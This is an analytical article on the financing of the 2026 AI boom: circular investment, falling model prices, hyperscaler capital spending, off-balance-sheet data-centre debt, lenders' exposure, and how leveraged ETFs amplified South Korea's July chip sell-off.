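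Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. At a gross margin of 75%, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, though no outside customer has paid for anything. This can be honest, since the chipmaker now owns shares that may well be worth $10 billion. But some of its sales depend on its own investments, and outsiders can't easily tell how much.

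Ordinary purchases create a similar problem when adding up demand. A law firm pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays Google for computing, and Google pays Nvidia for chips. Adding the three companies' revenues together counts some of the law firm's money more than once.

Circular financing does not yet explain much of the demand at Anthropic. Customers' payments equalled about 97% of operating costs in the third quarter, so the company did not need its suppliers' investments to cover most of its computing bill. The $26 billion is also small compared with the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that Anthropic had at the end of September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But that was before the third-quarter loss, and Goldman expects Anthropic to use up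 about $66 billion of cash in 2027, when suppliers' money could matter much more.

A little of Anthropic's revenue may come from other AI companies. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and that these probably include rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers. One company's accounts also can't show whether the whole industry can earn what its prices assume. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares and has not published a comparable prospectus.

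### Cheaper rivals

AI companies can earn little even when demand is real, because prices are falling. The price of processing a fixed amount of text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers would have to process 34 times as much text for spending to stay level. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July, Anthropic cut its Claude Opus prices by 20% in September, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

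Usage has so far grown fast enough to more than make up for lower prices. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. At Anthropic, price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

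Some customers also pay a premium for better models. On the developer platform Vercel, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. But the premium doesn't last. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so it has to keep paying to develop new ones to hold its position.

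Price competition threatens model developers more than it threatens chipmakers and cloud companies, which can sell computing power no matter which model customers prefer. An investor who buys AI shares as a group may correctly predict demand but still own companies that don't profit from it.

### How much revenue the building boom needs

Amazon expects about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Fitzgerald puts the total at $720 billion to $740 billion.

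Take the upper figure. If the equipment lasts five years, depreciation is $148 billion a year. A 10% annual return for the investors adds $74 billion, which brings the total to $222 billion. The companies have to find this from what remains of their revenue after running costs such as electricity and staff. If half of revenue remains, they need $444 billion a year:

Required revenue = spending × (1 ÷ life + return) ÷ margin = 740 × (0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 0.50 = 444

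The result depends heavily on the assumed life of the equipment and the assumed margin after running costs. The table gives the required yearly revenue in billions of dollars, still assuming a 10% return.

| Life of equipment | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1,069 | 641 | 458 |
| 5 years | 740 | 444 | 317 |
| 10 years | 493 | 296 | 211 |

The $444 billion figure is too high for several reasons. Some of the spending is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and all four companies need computers for their older businesses. If a quarter of the money goes to other purposes, the requirement falls to $333 billion. Meta may also earn much of its return through better-targeted advertising, which would not be labeled AI revenue. Finally, the calculation applies a 10% return to the full $740 billion every year, even though the companies gradually recover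 their outlay. Treating the outlay as a loan repaid in five equal yearly payments lowers the requirement to about $390 billion.

Assuming a single lifespan for all the assets is also crude, because buildings and power connections outlast chips. If a third of the money goes on equipment that lasts three years and the rest on assets that last twenty, the original calculation gives $362 billion.

But the calculation covers only one year of building. Spending $740 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years would eventually require about $2.2 trillion of yearly revenue, or nearly 2% of last year's world output of $118 trillion. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending could rise to $1.16 trillion in 2027, LaC News24 reports. On the same assumptions, that year's spending alone would add another $700 billion to the yearly revenue required.

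Amazon's figures illustrate how demanding this is. Its $220 billion of spending would need to bring in $132 billion of extra yearly revenue if all of it went on AI computing. Its cloud division's sales now run at $184 billion a year, about $52 billion more than a year ago. If they keep growing at 39%, they will rise by $132 billion in under two years. That would be a respectable result, but by then Amazon will also need a return on its 2027 spending, which Jassy expects to be "meaningfully more" than this year's.

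### A sound technology and a bad investment

In *AI and Financial Stability*, a paper for the ECB's forum in Sintra, Portugal, Slok (2026) argues that customers will eventually need all this capacity. AI has uses in every part of the economy, he argues, and demand for the infrastructure behind such general-purpose technologies has tended to grow until it exceeds supply. He therefore thinks AI computing is unlikely to hit the kind of ceiling that earlier building booms did. He compares today's construction with the railways and the American interstate highways, and considers a gradual and broadly positive transition the most likely outcome.

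Slok works for Apollo Global Management, a large private lender, so he has an interest in whether the assets hold their value. He mentions data centres with useful lives of 20 years, which may be fair for the buildings but not for the chips inside them. His argument also leaves out timing. Demand that overtakes supply after ten years would come too late for the owner of a three-year-old chip or a company that had run out of money.

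Slok does not treat success as certain either. If AI "underdelivers", he expects investors to cut their profit forecasts and share prices to fall. He expects this to happen faster than the economy would feel the effects of success. If AI "overdelivers", strong earnings could support today's valuations or push them higher, but more money would be at stake in any later reassessment.

The railway comparison is awkward for optimists too, because railway shares also soared and then fell. Koranyi and Canepa's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*, from the same forum, quotes a Bank for International Settlements report that found the AI investment boom resembled earlier episodes that ended in busts. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, pointed out that there was a dotcom bubble even though the internet "proved to be better than anybody imagined".

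Luke Yeaman, chief economist of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, told Cyber Daily that his bank does not think "this is dotcom 2.0". He considers the companies fundamentally solid and thinks AI could plausibly raise productivity by 1% a year, with a pessimistic estimate of 0.5% and an optimistic one of 2.5%. A 1% rise in world output would be worth about $1.2 trillion in the first year, well above the $444 billion in the example. So AI could plausibly be worth more to the world than it costs.

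AI companies may still not collect enough of that value, because when competition pushes down what they can charge, most of the gain goes to the businesses and households that use the technology. Yeaman himself called AI valuations high and said he expected some corrections. He is more confident about the companies than Schindler is, but both accept that valuations could fall.

### What a bubble would leave behind

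Some enthusiasts accept that there may be a bubble and welcome it. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying "Bubbles are great". In this view, bubbles draw huge sums into new technology and infrastructure that cautious investors would never fund. The railway tracks, power grids and telecoms networks of earlier booms remained useful after many of the companies that built them had failed. Global Crossing, which laid telecoms cables in the 1990s, went bust, and the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France needed new capital twice.

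Schmidt did not think the same would happen to today's financially strong AI companies. He argued that their investors are "not stupid" and expect an enormous return over a long period. He said a company that built an AI exceeding the sum of human knowledge would probably be worth more than any other in history. Even a small chance of that could justify a high share price, but the argument puts no limit on the price, so it can't show that any particular price is right.

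AI may also leave less behind than the railways did. Thornhill cites an estimate by the technology analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived assets such as Nvidia's processors. These stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years, so a processor left idle that long has lost most of its value for that work, whereas railway track was still usable if it took decades to attract enough passengers. The other two-thirds of the spending, which includes buildings and power supplies, should last longer. Azhar and Warren think the short life of chips may make companies invest with more discipline, because they must earn their money back within a few years.

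Even where the infrastructure lasts, the benefit goes to whoever uses it later, often after a new owner has bought it cheaply, and the original shareholders still lose their money. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, believes AI will transform the economy and create huge value, and also that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money."

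## How much of the AI boom is borrowed, and who lends

If a company builds a data centre with its own profits and attracts too few customers, its shareholders bear the loss. If it borrowed the money, part of the loss can fall on lenders, including insurers and pension funds whose customers never chose to invest in AI. Reports of Schindler's interview did not clearly separate this kind of debt from the money that investors borrow to buy AI shares.

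Until 2026 the hyperscalers had less need to borrow, because their older businesses brought in so much cash. This year most of them have spent more than their operations brought in, according to ECB findings in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, and they have sold over $200 billion of bonds in the United States. In January the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that put coming data centre spending at nearly $3 trillion. It cited estimates that companies would cover $1.4 trillion of this themselves by 2028 and raise only $200 billion through ordinary debt such as bonds, leaving about $1.4 trillion to come from less familiar kinds of finance. The hyperscalers' bond sales passed $200 billion in less than a year, much faster than forecasters expected.

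Reuters reported in late November that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending this year, so bonds would pay for about two-fifths of it if all the bond money went there. The true share may be lower, since companies also sell bonds to repay old ones and the Bank may have counted other companies. But this estimate leaves out data centres that other firms borrow to build and then rent to large cloud companies.

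### Who pays for one data centre

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is one of these. Meta formed a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specialises in private lending. Blue Owl's initial $27 billion investment does not appear in Meta's reported debt, according to Kundu's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion*. The project's expected cost has since risen to more than $50 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *The AI Illusion*, which cites the Japanese news organisation Nikkei.

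The borrower in such a deal is a special purpose vehicle, a company created to own one project. If it fails, its lenders can normally claim only the project and whatever others have guaranteed. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* found more than $120 billion of data-centre debt in such vehicles, according to ITC.ua's *Индустрия искусственного интеллекта скрывает $120 млрд долга за центры обработки данных*. About $60 billion was for Oracle's data centres, $30 billion for Hyperion and $20 billion for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The lenders included the investment firms Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and Blue Owl, and the bank JPMorgan.

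Lenders to a vehicle with only one building depend on that building's tenant. CursDeGuvernare's *Marile companii tehnologice ascund angajamente de plată*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Meta will rent Hyperion for four years from 2029, with the option to renew for up to 20 years. Because Meta can leave early, it has promised to compensate bondholders if the lease does not last the full 20 years. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts this guarantee at $28 billion.

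Much of the lenders' money belongs to other people. A private credit fund collects money from insurers and pension funds, often borrows more from a bank, and lends it all out. The tenant's rent passes through the vehicle and the fund to the insurers and pension funds, which use it to pay policyholders and pensioners.

Suppose a data centre costs $30 billion, with $3 billion from its owners and $27 billion from lenders. The tenant leaves when $24 billion of the debt is still unpaid, and the site sells for $14 billion. The owners lose their $3 billion, and the lenders are $10 billion short. If the tenant has guaranteed up to $8 billion, the lenders lose $2 billion. If the guarantee covers the whole shortfall, they lose nothing as long as the tenant can pay.

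Hyperion's original terms come close to a full guarantee, since Meta promised $28 billion on a $27 billion investment. If Meta left the project, the lenders would depend mainly on Meta's finances for repayment. The vehicle keeps the debt off Meta's books, but Meta still carries most of the risk. The lenders have less protection if the guarantee hasn't grown with the project's cost.

When a private credit fund loses money on its loans, its investors bear the loss before its bank does. Say a fund has lent $10 billion, using $8 billion from insurers and pension funds and $2 billion from a bank. If it loses $2 billion, the investors lose a quarter of their money and the bank is still repaid in full. The bank loses money only if the fund's losses exceed $8 billion. An insurer has to cover its share of the loss from its own capital, because it still owes its policyholders the same amount. A pension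 fund's share falls on the employer if the employer has promised fixed pensions, and otherwise on the members' savings.

The ECB found a similar pattern in May 2026 when it modelled a severe shock to private credit worldwide. According to Finance.ua's *ЄЦБ попередив про ризики «ШІ-бульбашки» для фінансової системи Європи*, the direct effect on banks was limited, while insurers and pension funds faced larger losses, mostly from the shock spreading to risky company loans, low-rated bonds and shares. The ECB did not consider private credit a direct threat to the euro area's financial system at the time, but said it could become one if AI lending kept growing quickly and the income from it disappointed.

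A delay can cause losses even if the tenant never leaves. Rent normally starts when the building is ready, but interest starts as soon as the vehicle borrows. At 7% interest, a year's delay on $27 billion of debt costs about $1.9 billion. The contracts decide whether the builder, the tenant or the owners pay this, and lenders lose money if none of them can. A long delay may also give the tenant the right to cancel. Local opposition can cause delays. *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom* (Hill, 2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, warned banks about such opposition on 13 November, along with opaque funding and hardware that quickly loses value.

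### Promises that do not count as debt

Meta has recorded no liability for its Hyperion guarantee because it does not expect to have to pay. The lease isn't on its balance sheet either, because under US accounting rules a company records a lease only once it can use the asset, which for Hyperion means 2029. Until then, Meta discloses the commitment in the notes to its accounts but does not include it in reported debt.

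Even the notes show only part of what Meta could pay. Meta puts its initial four-year commitment for Hyperion at about $12.3 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. If it stayed for 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $61.5 billion. By June, Meta had promised $347 billion under leases that had not yet begun, including the Hyperion lease.

A promise to pay $61.5 billion in rent over 20 years is a smaller obligation than a debt of $61.5 billion today, because money due later is worth less now. At an interest rate of 6%, the rent would be worth about $35 billion at the start of the lease. Accountants apply this adjustment, called discounting, to leases on the balance sheet but usually not to those in the notes, so adding up the notes makes the commitments look larger than they would as debt.

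### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first examined this borrowing closely in its *Financial Stability Report*, published on 13 November 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that none of the five previous editions had a section on data-centre debt. In February, Fed staff were still more worried about share prices than about technology companies' debt, according to *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026).

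The Fed found that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for "advanced computing" by October, apparently over roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The borrowers range from hyperscalers to data-centre developers. The Fed put the total outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion, but this covers only public debt, such as bonds that trade on markets. It said large private deals make the full amount hard to measure.

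Computing also accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds issued this year by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. Rating agencies consider investment-grade borrowers unlikely to default. Computing still makes up a much smaller share of all the bonds that investors hold, which include older bonds, banks' bonds and low-rated "junk" bonds.

The Fed's largest figure, more than $3 trillion, covers only Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle as of the end of June. It includes over $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and over $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses what it ordered. These amounts are not discounted to present value.

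The companies' leases, guarantees and contracts exceed $3 trillion without their ordinary debt, although CNA (2026) includes that debt in the figure. In a speech on 16 November, the Fed governor Michael Barr used the $3 trillion figure for obligations outside the balance sheet. He expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already done so by June. Together, the debt and these obligations come to about $3.8 trillion or more. Barr warned that the two are difficult to compare because companies discount one and not the other, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

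Others have added up such promises for different groups of companies:

| Who counted | Companies | Obligations outside the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Seven | Over $3 trillion |
| ECB | The same seven and Anthropic | $4.5 trillion |
| *Wall Street Journal* | The Fed's seven, SpaceX and AMD | About $3 trillion |
| Nikkei | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | $1.65 trillion |

The ECB's total comes from a box on AI debt in its November *Financial Stability Review*. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* reports that the total was 287% higher than in 2025, which implies about $1.2 trillion a year earlier. The ECB called these commitments "debt-like in economic terms", since the companies have to pay them out of future cash, as they would a loan. Anthropic most recently reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, which probably account for much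 of the gap between the ECB's total and the Fed's.

Including Anthropic also counts some computing capacity twice, much as adding up AI companies' revenues does. Google may have agreed to rent the data centre that will serve Anthropic, and it can pay the rent with Anthropic's payments. The sum is therefore a poor estimate of how much lenders could lose, though it shows how quickly companies have tied themselves to one another.

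### The lenders

Investment-grade technology companies issued most of the new computing debt, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). Ordinary savers often own such bonds through pension funds and bond funds. Many bond funds track an index weighted towards the biggest borrowers, so they lend more to hyperscalers as those companies borrow more, whatever the fund managers think of AI.

European savers are lending too. Hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August, and they now account for nearly 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to maturity. Realtid reports that the ECB saw a mismatch, because the debt often lasts longer than the advanced chips it pays for. If a company borrows $10 billion for chips, repays $1 billion a year and has to replace the chips after five years, it still owes $5 billion on equipment that no longer earns anything.

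Private credit is a growing source of loans for AI. The FSB's May 2026 report on private credit found that AI made up more than a third of deals in 2025. AI's share of all outstanding private loans is probably lower, because many of those loans date from years when AI companies borrowed less. The FSB estimated the private credit market at $1.5 trillion to $2.0 trillion and banks' credit lines to it at $220 billion, Shaping Tomorrow reports. Those credit lines equal about 11% to 15% of the market, compared with 20% in the example above, so investors in an average fund could absorb larger losses than in that example before a bank lost anything.

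Investors who hold data-centre developers' riskier debt are the most likely to take those losses. The Fed identified them as high-yield bond funds, which buy low-rated debt, along with life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders. Business development companies are US funds that lend to businesses and often take money from small investors.

Banks' exposure looks large in the United States and small in Europe, mainly because the two central banks measured different things. The Fed put the exposure of the largest US bank holding companies at close to $1 trillion, which covers large technology companies, data-centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit and the utilities that supply power. Much of that would be safe even in an AI slump, since Microsoft could repay its banks from its older businesses and households would still need electricity. In June,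 euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, including €11 billion that borrowers had not yet drawn, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*.

The ECB does not think euro area banks have material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets. It is more concerned about their close links with nonbanks, which may have lent to the same companies or invested in them.

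Lenders have become choosier this autumn. The ECB found that hyperscalers now pay more to borrow than other companies with the same credit ratings, especially on long-term bonds, and suggested that investors may consider the ratings too generous. Some lenders have become reluctant to take on more AI debt, and some companies have shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. Moody's, a rating agency, has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029. Even a company with a full data centre can get into trouble if it has to replace a cheap loan with an expensive one.

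### Whether the richest companies can absorb the losses

The main reason to think lenders are safe is that much of the debt is ultimately backed by some of the world's most profitable companies. If a small developer fails, a hyperscaler may repay the lenders under a guarantee, using money from its other businesses. The Fed accepted that the largest companies could absorb such losses and so limit the damage to the wider financial system. Barr said that the debt behind the boom was "still-limited" and that he was "less concerned about direct losses" than about forced selling by investors, as quoted in Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026). In January, the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had also judged the risks to financial stability moderate, although it said the boom would last only if AI companies met high expectations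 for their earnings.

Simple arithmetic supports this view. If a tenth of the seven companies' $3 trillion in commitments turned out to be worthless and they spread the loss over five years, they would lose a combined $60 billion a year. Nvidia alone made a profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter.

The Fed replied that large companies' exposure to a downturn could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets show. Their off-balance-sheet promises are nearly four times their ordinary debt, and some of these will cost them most in a downturn. Nvidia and other makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies buy on credit. Suppose a chipmaker guarantees that a batch of chips will sell for $4 billion after three years. It pays nothing if demand for AI is strong and they sell for more,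 but if demand collapses and they sell for $1.5 billion, it has to pay the lenders $2.5 billion just as its own sales are falling.

Barr gave a reason to expect more of these guarantees. Borrowing has become considerably more expensive for weaker companies in recent months, so they are replacing ordinary bonds with loans secured on chips or data centres. Lenders are more willing to make such loans if a larger company guarantees the value of the collateral. The guarantee protects lenders as long as the guarantor remains financially strong, but the guarantor will owe more if AI demand falls.

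Hyperscalers' income could shrink in the same downturn. By March, customers had signed contracts worth about $1.45 trillion with Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services and related business, NDTV Profit reports. This income would help the three companies pay what they owe. But some of their largest customers are AI developers that need investors' money or rapid growth to pay for these contracts. Anthropic, for example, has promised more than $230 billion to Google and Amazon. If developers could not pay, the cloud companies would lose the income and still have to pay for the data centres.

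Hyperscalers and chipmakers also own shares in many of these customers. Barr counted more than $100 billion of such investments in AI developers and cloud start-ups. He said the sums are small for the investors but critical for the recipients, which will eventually need to replace them with revenue from customers. If a large company stopped investing, it might therefore weaken a start-up whose debts it had guaranteed.

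Averages for the big technology companies also obscure Oracle's weaker position. Oracle had about $273 billion of obligations outside its balance sheet at the end of May, roughly 30 times as much as four years earlier. Many of them are leases on data centres for OpenAI, which has a $300 billion contract with Oracle. The rating agency S&P recently cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk, Kundu reports. Another cut could force some investors to sell Oracle's bonds, because many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt.

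The earlier telecoms boom is a warning, though the comparison is imperfect. Barr compared hyperscalers' spending and borrowing since 2020 with that of telecoms companies from 1995, when they built far more broadband capacity than customers needed at first. Hyperscalers had not yet overtaken the telecoms companies on either measure but "may do so soon", he said. Their strong cash flows had allowed them to build on a similar scale with less debt, at least until this year. That advantage will shrink if their investment keeps growing faster than their cash. The ECB expects the large US technology companies to invest $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*.

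In September and October the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms about threats to financial stability, and 87% named AI, up from 50% of 20 people in the spring. Some mentioned complex financing, but others meant cyber attacks or a fall in share prices, so the 87% is a poor measure of how many expect companies to default. In November the Bank of England warned specifically about AI financing, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this makes stress in one area more likely to spread.

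The evidence suggests that some lenders would take serious losses in an AI slump, particularly those who financed weaker companies without a strong guarantee. It does not show that the largest technology companies would be unable to pay. But a guarantee only moves a loss from one investor to another. If Meta had to pay Hyperion's bondholders $28 billion, Meta's shareholders would bear the loss instead.

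## How a fall in AI shares would spread

Schindler, quoted by Cyber Daily, illustrated the danger of borrowing to invest by comparing a "mom and pop" who put $100 into the stock market with a couple who leverage the same $100 ten times over. He said the repercussions are "much more significant" for the second couple when something makes the position unwind.

With tenfold leverage, the couple put in $100, borrow $900 and hold $1,000 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, they have $900 of shares and a $900 debt, so they have lost their entire $100. If they had not borrowed, they would have lost $10 and could wait for prices to recover.

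Even a 5% fall can force the couple to sell. They now have $950 of shares and still owe $900, which leaves $50 of their own. The fall has raised their leverage from ten to 19. If their lender limits leverage to ten, they must either pay in $45 or sell $450 of shares, nearly half of what they hold. Without spare cash they have to sell, even if they still think the company is excellent.

Whoever buys those shares will usually want a lower price. Suppose investors with tenfold leverage own 5% of a company, and that selling 1% of the company's shares lowers the price by 1%. After bad news takes 5% off the price, these investors have to sell about 2.4% of the company. That lowers the price by another 2.4%, which forces a smaller round of sales, and so on until the price has fallen by about 8%. If they own 10% of the company, the same news leads to a fall of about 12%. Doubling their stake more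 than doubles the extra fall, from about 3 percentage points to 7. In practice, the effect of sales on the price varies, and the spiral ends sooner if investors without debts buy.

The amount of selling also rises steeply with leverage. For an investor who wants to keep leverage at L:

Required sale = own money × L × (L − 1) × fall in price

| Leverage (L) | Shares held with $100 of own money | Fall that wipes out the $100 | Sale needed after a 1% fall |
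|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no borrowing) | $100 | 100% | $0 |
| 2 | $200 | 50% | $2 |
| 3 | $300 | 33% | $6 |
| 10 | $1,000 | 10% | $90 |

### Funds that sell when prices fall

Few brokers would lend a household nine times its own money to buy shares, but anyone with a brokerage account can buy a leveraged exchange-traded fund (ETF), which typically aims for two or three times the daily return of a share or index. AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, explains that the fund must reset its leverage at the end of every trading day to maintain that multiple. It therefore buys after prices rise and sells after they fall, in the amounts shown in the table. Investors never have to put more money into the fund, but they can't stop it from selling after a fall.

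Glow (2026), in *Friday Facts*, counted $230 billion in leveraged ETFs worldwide, about 1% of all the money in ETFs. He saw no significant increase in their use, because that share had stayed between 0.94% and 1.32% for three years. But it rose from the bottom of that range in March 2026 to the top in June, an increase of two-fifths, just before chip shares slumped in July.

Estimates of how much these funds trade vary widely. The bank Nomura estimates, according to Herald Business, that they must buy or sell about $9 billion for every 1% move in the market, so a 5% fall in one day would make them sell about $45 billion. Herald Business also cites a Barclays strategist who put the average for US funds at $20 billion a day over ten trading days, roughly four times the average for the year. AMRO puts trading at about $50 billion a day, but according to *杠杆ETF爆炸式增长，对美股的影响已不容忽视*, the Bloomberg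 strategist Simon White found that it passed $50 billion only on some days.

AMRO estimates that even $50 billion is only about 1.6% of daily trading in S&P 500 futures, so funds that track a broad index may have little effect on it. Their owners also tend to buy after a fall, which offsets some of the selling. AMRO is more concerned about funds that track one company, because all their trades affect the same share. The funds also trade mostly near the close, so fast traders can predict their sales and sell first.

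### South Korea in July 2026

South Korea had a severe AI sell-off in the month Schindler gave his interview. Its stock market depends heavily on Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centres. Fourteen leveraged ETFs, each tracking one of the two companies, began trading on 27 May. Investors were already borrowing heavily to buy shares. Herald Business' *Margin financing balance reaches 39.4 trillion won, up fivefold in a year* also reports that the assets of leveraged ETFs had nearly tripled in the first five months of the year, to 35.4 trillion won.

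When chip shares fell, brokers made customers sell if their remaining money no longer met the lenders' requirements. Hindustan Times' *Why leverage turned the AI chip sell-off into a market rout* reports that the KOSPI, the main Korean index, lost almost 11% in one day and as much as 12.6% the next day before closing 6% down. It had fallen almost 40% in little more than a month. The finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, apologised for allowing the single-company funds. On 16 July the authorities announced tighter rules, suspending new listings, banning marketing and raising the minimum deposit. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026) attributes the rules to concerns about price swings and investors' losses.

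Foreign money added to the swings. The Bank of Korea told parliament that overseas hedge funds had built up large leveraged positions in Korean chipmakers and then unwound them in July, according to Hedgeweek's *Bank of Korea flags chipmaker-linked derivatives*. It named Situational Awareness, a US hedge fund that focuses on AI, which had reportedly used leverage of up to four times, enough for a 25% fall to wipe out the investor's own money. Leveraged ETFs in Hong Kong that track the two chipmakers had also grown more than twentyfold in six months. These ETFs often get their leverage from banks through swaps, which are contracts that pay the return on a share. The banks protect themselves by trading Korean shares, futures and options, so a fund in Hong Kong can cause selling in Seoul.

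It is hard to say how much of the fall came from leverage. The Bank of Korea also blamed the market's concentration in chipmakers and changes in foreign investors' portfolios. On peak days, trading in the new single-company funds equalled about 40% of total KOSPI turnover, but much of that was presumably investors trading the funds with one another, which doesn't force a fund to sell anything. The funds' assets were less than 1% of the two companies' market value. Bloomberg nevertheless compared the episode with the 2018 collapse of funds linked to stock market volatility, according to *KOSPI ETF Turmoil Catches Wall Street’s Attention* (Seong, 2026).

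American investors lost heavily too. Hindustan Times reports that an ordinary fund of chip shares fell about 25% from its peak on 22 June, and a fund designed to triple the daily return fell nearly 63%. A triple-leveraged fund sells as prices drop, so in a steady 25% decline it would have lost about 58% rather than 75%. The other five points came from price swings, because the fund bought after rises and sold after falls. It would need to gain 170% to recover.

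### From shares to government bonds

Momentum strategies can add to a fall without any borrowed money. A fund using a simple version buys the shares that have risen most over the past year and sells those that drop down the ranking. After a long AI rally, it owns many AI shares, and a sharp fall makes it sell them. Funds with similar rules sell at about the same time. Regulation Tomorrow notes that Bailey's August letter mentioned these strategies. The money involved is hard to total because any fund manager can follow such a rule without advertising it.

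Hedge funds can carry losses from shares into markets unrelated to AI. They borrow mostly from prime brokers, the parts of large banks that lend to them and handle their trades. Bailey (2026) said in July, in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*, that prime brokerage balances were at a record high. The Bank of England's *FPC Summary and Record* (2026) warned that hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares also creates risks for government bonds, which many of the same funds own.

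Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $900 million. It holds $200 million of AI shares and $800 million of government bonds, and its lenders let it hold assets worth up to ten times its own money. If the shares fall 20%, the fund loses $40 million. With $60 million of its own money left, it can hold only $600 million of assets, but it has $960 million, so it must sell $360 million. Even if it sold all its shares, it would have to sell $200 million of bonds. Those sales would lower the value of bonds held by funds that own no AI shares.

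Forced sales of government bonds made them much harder to trade in March 2020, when the pandemic set off a rush for cash. In a speech that the FSB published in 2025, Bailey recalled that hedge funds had to unwind $90 billion of "basis trades", in which they buy government bonds with borrowed money and sell futures on them to profit from a small price difference. US corporate bond funds had weekly outflows of about 5% of their assets, or $109 billion, until central banks stepped in.

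A milder episode followed the start of the war in the Middle East in February 2026. Hedge funds' net borrowing against British government bonds fell by about 40% between December and mid-April, mostly in the first five weeks of the war. Bailey said the funds' selling had amplified the moves in bond yields, but the market kept working.

So far, falls in AI shares have not spread this way. The Bank of England said that forced selling had worsened July's drop in AI shares but caused "no spillover to core markets", according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. On 26 November, after Nvidia had lost nearly half its value, the Bank found only limited spillovers between markets. French government bonds had sold off, partly because hedge funds were reducing their leverage, but the sell-off had little effect on British ones.

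This is good evidence that the system can cope with a steep fall in chip shares. It is weaker evidence that the system could cope with a crash across the whole stock market, because the S&P 500 had dropped only about 7% from its record by early December. In the hedge fund example, a 7% fall in the shares would cost the fund $14 million. It would still have to sell $126 million of assets, but could do so without selling any of its bonds.

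### Spending, investment and growth

Households that never borrowed can also spread a fall by spending less when their savings shrink. Fortune (2026), in an article on a warning by the Bank for International Settlements, reports that households' exposure to shares has more than doubled relative to their incomes. If people cut yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar of lost wealth, the $8.7 trillion that the Nasdaq lost by 20 November would reduce spending by about $260 billion a year. The real effect is probably smaller, because foreigners and institutions own many of the shares, and people who had not yet spent their gains from earlier in the year may hardly react to losing them.

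A fall in share prices can also reduce investment, because companies find it harder to sell new shares and lenders who counted on those sales for repayment become more careful. The Straits Times reports that the smart ring maker Oura was one of several companies that delayed their stock market debuts this year because of volatile prices. AI developers that do not yet earn enough to pay for their computing are more vulnerable than Microsoft or Alphabet, which can pay for much of their construction from current sales.

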